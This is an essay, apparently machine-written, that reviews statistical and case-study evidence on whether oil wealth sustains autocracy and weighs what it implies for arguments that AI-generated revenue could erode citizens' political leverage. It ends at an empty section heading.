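# Skeptics of the political resource curse and what their findings imply for AI

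## The claim that oil money sustains autocracy, and its use in writing about AI

The political resource curse is the claim that natural resource wealth, above all oil, makes a country less democratic or keeps it from becoming democratic. Specialists on the Middle East developed it from the 1970s onward, largely to explain why Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia grew rich but stayed autocratic, when rising incomes usually go with democracy. They argued that a government funded by oil has little need to tax its people, and that rulers who don't need those taxes have less reason to give anyone a say.

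Writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied the claim that oil money sustains autocracy to AI. They argue that if machines come to produce most wealth, governments will raise their revenue from AI companies and hardly any from wages, and ordinary people may lose whatever political influence their work now gives them. No such economy exists yet. The closest real case is oil states, whose governments grew rich without needing much work from their citizens, so the AI argument depends on what political scientists believe about oil, and they disagree. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, for example, deny that there is any general resource curse.

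### Rent and the rentier state

In economics, rent is income well above the cost of producing something, and most of the revenue from oil that is cheap to produce is rent. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, traces the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that high wages and profits cause high prices, while high rent is a result of high prices. The owner of an oilfield gets richer when the price of oil rises, even if nobody does any extra work.

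Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Beblawi, an Egyptian economist and banker, added the conditions that only a few people produce the wealth while the majority share in spending it, and that the government is the main recipient. Both men thought it mattered that the money came from abroad. Foreign rent can support a whole country without a productive economy, while a landlord class that collects rent at home needs one around it. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, which fitted this definition closely, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of budget revenue but employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of workers. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a volume on the subject with Beblawi in 1987, distinguished production states, which must tax what their people make, from allocation states,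 which hand out what comes in from abroad.

The oldest explanation of how oil money protects a ruler is that it keeps taxes low. Historians of early modern England and France argue that subjects demanded representation when monarchs tried to tax them, and a ruler with oil can avoid that bargain. Some Middle East scholars doubt that this account of Europe applies to the region. John Waterbury pointed out that heavy taxation there had produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

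Rulers can also spend the money to buy support. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices largely unrelated to market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. The states then provided public jobs, free schooling and health care. Citizenship also became a source of income, because a foreigner who wanted to practise a trade needed a national as sponsor, and the sponsor took a share of the proceeds.

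The remaining mechanism is repression. Citizens may want democracy as much as people anywhere else, but oil money lets the ruler pay for enough police and soldiers to deny it to them. During the oil boom of the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

### What Ross measured

For three decades the evidence for this came mostly from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government was autocratic, with or without oil. Then Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using the Polity score, a standard index of how democratic a country is. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (the club of mostly rich industrial countries) and the country's own score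 five years before.

Oil exporters were found to be less democratic. On a Polity scale from 0 to 100, a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 15 points lower because of its oil. That is a real drop, but much smaller than the gap between a dictatorship and a democracy. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming yields little rent and employs many people.

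Ross then tested how oil might have this effect. If it works partly through low taxes, the effect should shrink once the calculation includes taxes, and it shrank by 17 per cent. Government spending accounted for about 7 per cent and military spending for about 6, though Ross found no link between oil wealth and the number of soldiers. The tests were crude and used different samples, so these percentages cannot be added together. Low taxes, the explanation that AI writers have adopted, accounted for only a modest share of the effect Ross measured.

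Ross also tested a mechanism that does not involve the state. In ordinary economic growth, people acquire schooling and specialised skills that give them bargaining power against elites. Growth from oil may not build those skills. Ross found at least limited support for this mechanism too, and it is close to the worry that AI will leave workers with skills that no longer give them bargaining power.

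*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of the field, describes a field experiment that gives more direct evidence on taxes. Among 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia, those who received a "taxation" treatment monitored public officials more closely, while those who received a "windfall" treatment did not. The experiment supports the psychology behind the theory, but monitoring a local official is very different from bringing down a regime.

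### Saudi Arabia, Denmark and the missing comparison

Haber and Menaldo use Saudi Arabia and Denmark to illustrate a problem with statistics of this kind. Saudi Arabia has much more oil and much less democracy than Denmark. The two countries also differ in religion, climate, neighbours and several centuries of political history, any of which might explain the gap in democracy. An omitted variable is a cause of this sort that the researcher has left out of the calculation. If it tends to occur with both oil and autocracy, the researcher will wrongly attribute its effect to oil.

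Nobody can observe how Saudi Arabia would be governed today if it had never had oil, so researchers need a substitute for this counterfactual. Denmark is a bad one because its religion and history are so different. A better one may be Saudi Arabia itself at another time. Researchers make this kind of comparison with country fixed effects, a statistical method that removes every lasting difference between countries, so that each country is compared with itself over time. They ask whether a country was less democratic in the years when it had more oil income. Its religion and distant past are much the same throughout, so they do not affect the comparison.

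The method can miss an effect of oil. A country that was autocratic before its oil and autocratic afterwards shows no change in its score, even if oil is the reason it never changed. In a footnote to the 2001 article, Ross reports that oil was no longer statistically significant with fixed effects. Only income and the country's earlier score remained significant, so a skeptic can read the footnote as a refutation, while a defender can read it as a sign that the test was too insensitive to detect an effect.

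Researchers also have to decide how to measure oil wealth. Ross's first measure, fuel exports as a share of the economy, is higher when a country is poor, because poor countries use little of their own fuel and have small economies. Later work mostly uses oil income per head, which is the value of a country's oil production divided by its population, regardless of who receives the money. Fiscal reliance, the share of government revenue that comes from oil, gas or minerals, is closer to the theory, because the theory is about rulers who don't need taxes. But governments conceal these figures, and a state too weak to collect taxes will have high fiscal reliance even if it produces only a modest amount of oil.

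### Four claims under one name

By 2015 Ross was defending a narrower claim than "oil is bad for democracy". It helps to distinguish four claims that people often make together.

One claim is that oil lowers the level of democracy, as measured by a country's score. An autocrat who closes newspapers and abolishes a powerless parliament may lower the country's score on the Polity scale from 20 to 10, and this counts as a loss of democracy even though the country was already a dictatorship.

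Another claim is that oil blocks transitions from autocracy to democracy. This version has the best evidence. Ross reports that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico has successfully become democratic. A meta-analysis of 29 studies, with 246 separate estimates, found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy in general, and several newer studies find a negative effect even with country fixed effects.

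From 1960 to 1979, however, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes this change to the 1970s, when most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries and rents that had gone to foreign companies began going to governments. If he is right, this strengthens the rentier theory, because the politics changed when rulers began receiving the money. The timing also means that the evidence for the effect comes from roughly three decades, which were unusual for democracy everywhere.

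Studies conflict on a separate claim, that oil destroys existing democracies. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a smaller group finds that it stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions but undermines poor ones with weak institutions. Local studies in countries including Brazil, India and the United States agree that windfalls have a milder effect, keeping elected officials in office longer. This is the relevant evidence for what AI might do to an established democracy, since the firmer results on autocracies don't apply to democracies.

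The last claim, that oil leaves citizens poor, can be false where the claim about transitions is true. One of the three routes requires it to be false, since a ruler who buys off the population has to give people something.

### What three AI texts take from the theory

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine coined the term "intelligence curse" in 2025 for the claim that AI able to replace labour will remove the incentive of states and firms to invest in people. In their account, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Oil removed much of the first reason in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman, and AI would remove it nearly everywhere. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine forecast that the curse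 will have taken hold when other states have a similar fiscal reliance on AI companies. Norway does not fit this forecast well, because it has considerable fiscal reliance on oil and an excellent democracy. Drago and Laine credit the institutions that Norway had before it found oil.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) rely less on the oil states in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states serve human interests partly because of elections and partly because states cannot function without people who pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. They use rentier states to show what happens when one of those dependencies weakens. Without taxation, citizens engage less in politics, and the government can pay important groups for their loyalty. They warn that if AI systems come to generate much of the economic value, one of the main forces that keep citizens involved in politics and states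 democratic could start to weaken. For the oil states, they cite Beblawi and Luciani's 1987 volume, which predates the statistical work.

Neither text keeps the old condition that the rent must come from abroad. A government that taxed AI companies would draw largely on its own economy. Dropping the condition does less harm than it might seem to. Mahdavy and Beblawi cared about foreign money because it could support a state without a productive population, and productive machines inside the country could do the same.

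In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the boldest use of the comparison with oil states. They propose a surcharge on AI use, levied on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. One of their reasons is that a state that relies on taxes from AI will stop attending to its citizens, as they believe oil states have done. Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have abundant resources, they write, "yet most of their citizens live in abject poverty". They argue that governments should therefore pass such taxes before they lose all incentive to do so.

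### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The statement is wrong for Oman. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a small oil producer in central Africa. Both countries had resource rents of just over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat has ruled each for most of the time since.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average |
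|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

A country where most families lived in abject poverty is unlikely to have brought child mortality down to nine, though child mortality is not a measure of income. Saudi Arabia does not fit the description either. Ross sees little doubt that countries with its extreme concentration of oil are far richer than they would be without it. Venezuela has come much closer to fitting since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but in earlier decades scholars cited it as a democracy that spent its oil money on broad welfare. Equatorial Guinea would have been a better example for Irwin and colleagues than any of the three countries they chose.

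Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of an organised movement with mass support that wants to take over the central government. Without such a threat, they expect rulers with oil to share the proceeds among a small circle and neglect everyone else, which is just what Drago and Laine expect of rulers with AI. A threatened ruler has reason to provide welfare because it can draw people away from the movement, and a ruler with oil can pay for both clinics and soldiers, where a poorer ruler would have to choose. Separatists do not have this effect, since better schools across the whole country would not satisfy a demand to leave it.

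In Oman the change happened under one dynasty. Oil revenue began in the 1960s under Sultan Said, who refused to spend it on his people and thought education dangerous. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people", he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. That year a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar became an openly Marxist movement that aimed to take the whole country, and in 1969 a second group formed to recruit discontented young Omanis well beyond Dhofar. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Total spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Defence still took 45 per cent of a far larger budget in 1975.

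British advisers and a family quarrel also contributed to this, so Eibl and Hertog tested the idea worldwide. For each country that faced a serious movement against its regime, they used data from countries that did not to estimate how its schooling and health would otherwise have developed. In oil-rich countries where the movement sought control of the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated over the following 15 years. Results for primary schools were mixed, and Eibl and Hertog found no consistent gain in countries without oil or in those that faced separatists.

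Oman contradicts the claim about poverty but fits the claim about autocracy fairly well. Qaboos built the schools to keep power, and he ruled until his death in 2020. The case also shows an error in the reasoning about incentives. The sultans no longer needed their subjects' taxes once they had oil, but they still had to worry about their subjects, and they built the welfare state because of that worry. Drago and Laine accept this reading of Oman but reply that a government with advanced AI might no longer have to worry about its subjects.

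## Haber and Menaldo's case that there is no general curse, and the reply to it

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, a 2011 article by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, is the best-known attack on the political resource curse. They start from the point that countries do not come to rely on oil at random. A state too weak to collect much tax relies heavily on any oil revenue it has, and the same weakness may keep it autocratic. State weakness would then be an omitted variable that causes both the reliance on oil and the autocracy.

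To address this, they followed each country from before it had any oil, using data on 168 countries from 1800 to 2006. For 18 of these countries, they also calculated fiscal reliance for each year, adapting a measure used by the political scientist Michael Herb.

Haber and Menaldo first plotted resource wealth against the Polity score for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In 8 countries, democracy tended to fall as resource wealth rose, which is what the theory predicts. In 19, it tended to rise, which they called possible evidence of a "resource blessing". The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

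Mexico's history shows why graphs like these are evidence against the theory. In 1918 Mexico became the first country to produce oil worth $100 per head, and its government nationalised the industry in 1938. One party ruled for about seven decades, but the country became democratic at the end of the century while it was still a major producer. Iran's history is harder to interpret. It was a monarchy before anyone struck oil there in 1908, and its oil revenue soared in the early 1970s. The shah fell in 1979 anyway, and another autocracy followed.

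### How the error-correction model works

Haber and Menaldo did not rely on graphs alone. Their main statistical tool was an error-correction model, which separates the small change in a country's score from one year to the next from the level at which the score eventually settles. The version that matters most here covers 163 countries. It includes country fixed effects and takes account of income, civil war and the spread of democracy in the region and the world. Leaving those out, it looks like this:

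change in Polity score = 0.055 × last year's oil income − 0.087 × last year's Polity score

Oil income is in thousands of dollars per head. If a country's oil income rises permanently by $1,000 per head, its score in the model rises by 0.055 points in the first year. In the second year the oil adds another 0.055, but the score also loses 8.7 per cent of the first year's gain. This loss grows as the gain accumulates, until it offsets the yearly 0.055 and the score levels off. The total gain is then 0.055 / 0.087, or about 0.63 points, half of which comes within about eight years.

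The sign is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and Haber and Menaldo emphasized this. But the effect is tiny, since even a rise of $10,000 per head would move a country by only 6 points out of 100. The result is therefore better evidence of no curse than of a blessing.

Haber and Menaldo also compared oil countries with their neighbours. They subtracted from each country's score the average score of countries in the same region that did not rely on oil or minerals, then tested whether the difference changed with the amount of oil. Again they found no curse. Critics have accused them of leaving out countries without oil, but that is true of only part of their work, since this comparison includes such countries.

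### Who received the money before the 1970s

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen, an economist in Oslo, and Michael Ross use Haber and Menaldo's own data to reply. They object first that the data for most years since 1800 contain no information about oil. Nobody produced oil before 1860. Mexico was the first country to reach $100 of oil income per head (in 2007 dollars). Only four countries had reached that level by 1949, but there were 49 by 2006.

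Even where there was oil, the government often received little of the rent. Seven Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, dominated the trade until about 1970. They controlled the wells in most producing countries, the tankers and the marketing, so they could sell crude cheaply to their own subsidiaries and book the profit elsewhere. Then demand grew faster than new discoveries, exporters began to act together through OPEC, and prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1978. Governments seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976, and those that didn't could still extract better contracts. Andersen and Ross cite Bernard Mommer's estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

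If few rulers had oil money to spend before the 1970s, then Haber and Menaldo combined about 175 years in which the theory predicts little effect with about 30 in which it predicts a large one. An average over the whole period could easily hide an effect in the last 30 years.

This also undermines tests that Haber and Menaldo ran on the 18 countries with fiscal data. Those tests look for a stable long-run relationship, in which a given reliance on oil goes with the same level of democracy in 1990 as in 1930. Andersen and Ross reply that nobody who thinks the 1970s changed the politics of oil should expect such a relationship.

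### The missing control group

Their other objection is that the graphs follow each oil state alone, without comparing it to similar states that have no oil. If an oil state's Polity score rises from 20 to 30 over the same decades in which similar states without oil go from 20 to 60, a graph of the oil state alone will show oil and democracy rising together, which suggests that oil helped. Comparing it with the other states suggests that something held it back.

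Oil states became more democratic on average after the 1970s, but other countries moved further and faster. Andersen and Ross calculated the average annual rate at which countries became democratic. Between 1940 and 1980, it was 1.74 per cent for countries with more than $100 of oil income per head and 1.67 per cent for the rest. From 1981 to 2002, it was 1.56 per cent for the oil countries and 3.70 per cent for the rest.

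These small yearly rates add up over time. An autocracy with a 3.70 per cent chance of becoming democratic each year has about a 53 per cent chance of doing so within 20 years. At 1.56 per cent a year, the chance is about 27 per cent. For major producers, with more than $500 per head, the yearly rate was 0.74 per cent, compared with 3.51 per cent for all other countries. Over 20 years, the chances are about 14 per cent and 51 per cent.

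The change was therefore mostly in the countries without oil, where the rate more than doubled after 1980 while the rate for oil producers barely moved. Oil doesn't seem to have made the producers more autocratic than before. If it had an effect, it kept them out of a wave of democratisation that reached other autocracies in the 1980s and 1990s. Comparing each country only with its own past would not reveal such an effect.

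These raw rates, however, don't account for region, religion or other differences between countries such as Kuwait and Poland. Haber and Menaldo built their model to adjust for such differences, so the stronger test is whether the gap in rates remains in their model.

### The same model with a break around 1980

Andersen and Ross reran the model on the same countries and years with the same controls, and reproduced the coefficient of 0.055 exactly. They then let oil have one effect before a chosen year and another after it. They couldn't say in advance which year was right, so they tried every second year from 1976 to 1990. They also ran a version that measures changes over five years, because most oil states have savings funds that shield their budgets from a single bad year, and institutions rarely change within a year.

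| Last year before the break | Effect of oil after the break, over one year | Effect of oil after the break, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| 1980 | −0.10 | −0.49 |
| 1984 | −0.29* | −1.45* |
| 1990 | −0.18* | −0.89* |

*Change in Polity score (0 to 100) for each $1,000 of oil income per head. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.*

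With the break at 1980, the estimated effect of oil turns negative, but it is too uncertain to rule out zero at the usual significance level. With breaks from 1982 on, it is clearly negative, and it is most negative with the break at 1984. The same division as before gives a long-run effect for the 1980 break of −0.099 / 0.087, or about −1.1 points per extra $1,000, compared with Haber and Menaldo's +0.63. For the 1984 break it is about −3.4, assuming scores adjust at the same speed.

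Andersen and Ross use a related model to estimate the size of these effects. They consider a country whose oil income rises by $2,618 per head, which is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ. Over five years, its democracy score falls by 1 point if the break is at 1980 and by 4.7 points if it is at 1984. At most, oil accounts for about a third of one per cent of the change in democracy within countries since 1945. Most of those countries had little oil or were already democracies, and they estimate that the share rises to about 4.5 per cent among autocratic oil producers after 1984.

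They put the long-run falls even lower, at 0.6 and 2.9 points, but this looks like a mistake. In their model, about 60 per cent of a country's score carries over from one five-year period to the next, so the effect of a lasting rise in oil income should build up. Their coefficients imply a long-run fall of about 2.5 points for the 1980 break and 11 or 12 for the 1984 one. The 1984 fall is no longer trivial, though it is far smaller than the gap between a dictatorship and a democracy.

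Andersen and Ross think all of these figures are too low, because the model assumes that oil has the same effect on autocracies and democracies. If oil makes autocracies less likely to democratize but has no effect on democracies, a single estimate for both will understate its effect on autocracies. That is a fair defence, but it also means that neither side's preferred model directly tests the best-supported claim, that oil blocks transitions from autocracy to democracy.

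### Two results for the same decades

Haber and Menaldo had anticipated the objection about the 1970s. In their 2011 article they repeated their test using only the years 1973 to 2006, and the effect of oil was still positive. So both sides have used the same data for much the same decades and found effects with opposite signs.

The date may be part of the explanation. The table shows no clear effect with a break at 1976, and Andersen and Ross report that the change in oil's effect disappears entirely if the break is any earlier. A test that begins in 1973 includes nearly a decade in which, by their account, oil had not yet made much difference.

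The comparisons also differ. When Haber and Menaldo drop everything before 1973, country fixed effects compare each country with its own average for 1973 to 2006. Saudi Arabia had a lot of oil in all of those years, so the model can only test whether it became more democratic when oil was cheap, as in the late 1990s, than when it was expensive, as around 1980. Andersen and Ross keep the earlier years, so their model can also detect whether countries with a lot of oil fell behind the others after 1980, compared with where they had stood before.

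The second comparison is closer to the theory. Haber and Menaldo themselves describe the curse as a claim about levels, meaning that a country with a lot of oil should be less democratic than it would be with little. A ruler with savings has no reason to call elections because the oil price fell for a year or two. But this comparison also has a weakness, because it attributes to oil the effects of anything else that held oil countries back after 1980.

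Andersen and Ross argue that it is hard to think of a rival cause that would appear around 1980. But country fixed effects remove the influence of a lasting difference between countries, such as a long history of monarchy, only if that influence is constant over time. A long-established ruling family might have made no difference in 1960, when few autocracies were becoming democratic, but a great deal of difference in 1990, when many were. In the data, this would look the same as an effect of oil that began around 1980.

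Evidence on when each government took control of its oil could help separate these explanations. If the money is the cause, countries that nationalised early should have diverged early. Andersen and Ross used a single date for the whole world because the transfer of control often took five or ten years and the records were poor. They say they cannot prove the link to nationalisation.

### Whether politics decides how much oil a country has

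In *The Institutions Curse*, Menaldo (2016) argues that governments in much of the developing world inherited weak institutions and turned to oil and minerals because they could not build a modern, varied economy. On this account, reliance on oil is a symptom of a weak state. He also argues that the money helps such states by paying for administration and industry they would otherwise lack, and that it may even make democracy more likely.

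Both sides' statistics are open to challenge because oil income depends on more than geology. The location of oil may be an accident of nature, but income from it also depends on whether anyone looked for it and had the capital to extract it. A government desperate for revenue may push production up. If it is desperate because its institutions are failing, democracy may suffer at the same time for reasons unrelated to oil. Country fixed effects don't solve this, because a state's strength can change over time.

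The bias can also run the other way. Brooks and Kurtz (2016), in *Oil and Democracy*, argue that industrialisation produces both oil revenue and democracy, especially where the state led it. A country that trains engineers and builds heavy industry can find and pump more oil, and its society also becomes more likely to demand democracy. Using data for 1970 to 2006 and the history of Latin America, they conclude that oil is not necessarily a curse and may be a blessing. They also find that the politics of a country's neighbours strongly affects its own.

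Their argument also casts doubt on the idea of a blessing. If industrialisation produces both oil and democracy, the two will rise together even if oil contributes nothing to democracy. Andersen and Ross suspect something similar in the years before 1980, because rich democracies invest far more than other countries in extracting oil and minerals. They treat the positive effect that sometimes appears in those years as an unsolved puzzle.

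One way round the problem is to use the world price of oil, which most governments can't control. Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei (2012) did this in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy* and found that oil exporters became more democratic after prices rose. That supports the skeptics without relying on how much oil each country chose to pump. But like Haber and Menaldo's test for 1973 to 2006, it measures what happens when oil income rises or falls, so it can't show whether decades of high income kept a country from ever becoming democratic.

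### The Gulf monarchies

Smith and Waldner (2021) argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the many studies have not settled the question because they are often about different things. They cite Silje Aslaksen, who, like Haber and Menaldo, used country fixed effects but did find a curse. In that study, an increase of 10 per cent in oil's value as a share of the economy went with a long-run loss of about half a point on a seven-point index of political rights. This conflicts with Haber and Menaldo's result, but the two studies used different measures of both oil and democracy, so neither simply refutes the other.

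Smith and Waldner put more weight on differences between regions. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while the Middle East's have stayed firmly autocratic. Most African producers made some progress and then stalled or slid back, and those in Southeast Asia split between new democracies and durable dictatorships. These differences would be hard to explain if oil had the same effect everywhere. Smith and Waldner look for the explanation in the institutions autocrats had built and the groups they relied on for support.

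Smith and Waldner describe a study by Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon of 46 African countries between 1960 and 1995, in which the countries most dependent on resources had Polity scores about 8 points lower than the least dependent. Before 1990 resources made little difference, because nearly every country scored very low. The gap opened when the end of the Cold War brought a rush of democratic reforms. This fits well with Andersen and Ross's idea that oil helps autocrats withstand a democratic wave. But the gap opened more than a decade after the main nationalisations, which suggests that its timing depends at least as much on when the wave arrives as on when governments get the money.

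The boldest claim in the book is that the curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Menaldo had raised the same possibility in a 2016 chapter, "Oil curse or monarchical exceptionalism?" The suspicion is reasonable, because Andersen and Ross list only eleven countries that already had more than $500 of oil income per head in 1970, and six of them are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These six therefore strongly influence any result for "major producers".

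Smith and Waldner add that the small Gulf principalities are a case of survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. Oil helped these sheikhdoms survive as independent states. Larger neighbours absorbed most similar sheikhdoms that had no oil, so the data don't include them as countries that might have become democratic. The proper counterfactual for Qatar may be a province of a larger country, and no country's Polity score can substitute for that. Smith and Waldner no longer find a curse when they correct for this bias.

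If they are right, the six monarchies are poor evidence for a general law about oil. But leaving them out removes most of the countries where oil income has been highest for longest. The remaining producers, such as Mexico and Indonesia, had much less oil per citizen, and their governments still needed other revenue. These countries became democratic, which is good evidence against a curse at moderate levels of oil wealth, but we can learn little from them about a government that can pay for almost everything without its people's work.

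## Dunning and Herb on why oil money need not harm democracy

Haber and Menaldo found no average effect of oil on democracy. That result could also arise if oil helps democracy in some countries and harms it in others. Thad Dunning and Michael Herb each gave a reason to expect this. Dunning argues that oil money can make the rich more willing to live under democracy. Herb argues that oil makes countries richer, which usually favours democracy, so studies that count only the harm overstate the net harm.

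### Why oil might reconcile the rich to democracy

In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning, a political scientist then at Yale, starts from a democracy in which most voters are fairly poor and a small elite is rich. The voters' government decides how to spend the oil money and how heavily to tax. The elite then decides whether to back a coup. Regardless of oil or taxes, the plotters risk failing and ending up in prison or exile. If the coup succeeds, the elite controls both the oil money and the tax rate.

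In the familiar curse, oil makes control of the state more valuable, which tempts the elite to seize it. But oil also pays for public spending that voters would otherwise fund by taxing the rich, so democracy costs the rich less. Dunning also counts land reform and other transfers of private wealth from rich to poor as taxes.

The elite also has to consider that its chance to stage a coup may not last, and that a government can then withdraw concessions it made under threat. A promise of low taxes is therefore hard to believe by itself. Oil makes it more believable, because a government with its own income has less reason to raise taxes later. But oil doesn't make a promise to share the oil money more believable, because voters can break that promise as soon as the elite is too weak to object.

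Dunning expects inequality of private wealth to determine which effect is stronger. Where a few families own most of the land and industry, voters have a lot to gain by taxing them, and oil money spares those families a large loss by replacing those taxes. Oil money replaces little redistribution where private wealth is spread more evenly, so the temptation to seize the state matters more.

### A worked example

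The numbers here are illustrative, not Dunning's. Suppose that oil brings in 60 a year and each unit of oil money replaces one unit of taxes on the elite. A coup would free the elite from those taxes and let it keep half the oil money, or 30.

| | Taxes on the elite without oil | Taxes on the elite with oil | Gain from a coup without oil | Gain from a coup with oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal country | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
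| More equal country | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 + 30 = 30 |

In the very unequal country, oil cuts the gain from a coup from 100 to 70. If a coup costs the plotters 80, they will attempt one only if there is no oil. In the more equal country, oil raises the gain from 20 to 30, so a coup that costs 25 is worthwhile only with oil.

More generally, let T be the taxes that voters would take from the elite without oil, R the oil rent, and s the share of the rent that the elite would keep after a coup. Without oil, the gain from a coup is T. With oil, it is:

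gain = (T − R, or zero if R is larger than T) + s × R

Oil therefore makes a coup less attractive whenever s × R, which is 30 in this example, is less than T. But oil can never save the elite more than T, while the gain from seizing the rent grows with the size of the rent. If the rent in the very unequal country were 400 instead of 60, a coup would be worth 200, twice as much as without oil. On these assumptions, inequality protects democracy only where the rent is not too large compared with the private wealth that voters could tax. Dunning similarly distinguishes having a lot of resources from depending on them. Australia, Canada and the United States are rich in resources but get most of their income from elsewhere.

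The example also depends heavily on voters using oil money to cut taxes on the rich. They could instead spend the oil money and still tax the rich. If each unit of oil money replaced only half a unit of taxes, a coup in the very unequal country would be worth 70 + 30 = 100, the same as without oil.

### Dunning's statistical tests

Dunning tested the theory on data that follow many countries over time, to see whether the effect of oil changes with inequality. In *The Democratic Effect of Rents*, a later chapter of the book, he reports that the evidence broadly supports the theory. He also reports that oil promotes autocracy on net when the conditions he studied are at their average values. He therefore accepts the pattern Ross found but thinks it combines countries where oil harms democracy with others where it helps. In Latin America, which has long been very unequal, he found that countries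 with more oil and other resources tended to be more democratic.

Ross himself endorsed the book and called Dunning's argument "compelling." In his summary, oil dependence may hinder democracy where inequality is low and foster it where inequality is high.

Haber and Menaldo objected that Dunning's measure of inequality leaves out the oil sector. Dunning left it out because his theory is about the private wealth that voters would tax if there were no oil. But the objection matters most in countries that depend heavily on oil, where the measure covers only a small part of the economy. The measure can also miss people who got rich from oil contracts or senior jobs in the industry, whom voters might like to tax. A country could then look fairly equal in the data even though its wealth is very unequally distributed.

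The Latin American result is also weaker support than it seems. Besides inequality, the region's countries share early independence and long experience with elections, and any of these could change how oil affects democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per head on three measures of democracy. They also tested whether Latin America differs and found no significant effect there either. This counts against both a general curse and a benefit specific to the region. Dunning acknowledges that his statistics alone can't rule out other explanations, and he relies on case studies to support the mechanism.

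### Venezuela before and after 1998

Venezuela is Dunning's most important case. Military coups ended one South American democracy after another in the 1960s and 1970s, but Venezuela, one of the world's oldest oil exporters, kept its elected governments. Its oil revenue fell steeply in the 1980s and the decline deepened in the 1990s. The country had deadly riots in 1989 and two failed coups in 1992. Dunning points out that oil money and democratic stability rose and fell together, whereas under the usual theory they should move in opposite directions.

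This compares Venezuela with itself over time, so its colonial history cannot explain the change. The Latin American debt crisis cannot easily explain it either, because Argentina and Brazil became democratic in the 1980s while in serious economic trouble. The case is good evidence that oil money can support a democracy.

Venezuela is weaker evidence that oil supports democracy by sparing the rich from taxes. Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, describes an older explanation by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl. She argued that oil undermined Venezuelan agriculture, so landowners moved to the cities and lost their power over the countryside, while a middle class grew that could support democracy. Benjamin Smith's work suggests a simpler explanation, that oil money helps any kind of government survive. Most oil exporters were autocracies to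 begin with, so oil would mostly preserve autocracy, but in Venezuela it would have preserved democracy for as long as the money lasted.

Hugo Chávez, who had led the first of the 1992 coup attempts, won the presidential election of 1998. Over the next decade, he gained control of the courts and the state oil company and won a referendum to abolish term limits. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, took power from the elected legislature and stayed in office through elections that most outside observers considered fraudulent.

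The April 2002 coup against Chávez fits Dunning's theory well. Business leaders and military officers removed him for two days after he had decreed a land reform and tried to take charge of the state oil company. The elite was fighting over both redistribution and the oil money, which are the two motives in Dunning's model.

The rest of the decline does not fit Dunning's theory. Chávez weakened democracy most during the 2000s, when oil prices were rising and the theory predicts a more stable democracy. In Dunning's basic model, the only threat to democracy comes from an elite that wants lower taxes. But in Venezuela an elected president abolished democracy, with the support of many poor voters and with oil money to spend on them. One could extend the model to include presidents, who can want to keep control of the oil money just as much as generals or landowners can, but then low taxes on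 the rich would no longer be enough to protect democracy.

The problem goes beyond Venezuela. Herb recounts Kurt Weyland's 2009 argument that rents let governments in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia attack free-market policies outright, while left-wing governments in Brazil, Uruguay and Chile had to work within them. Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia are also three of the four Latin American cases in which Dunning found that rents helped democracy. Weyland was explaining how far to the left a government moved, not how autocratic it became, but Herb thinks the moderate governments were better for democracy. He finds Dunning's argument convincing for Venezuela at certain times and less so for Botswana, a diamond exporter and Dunning's African case.

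### Herb's estimate of democracy without oil

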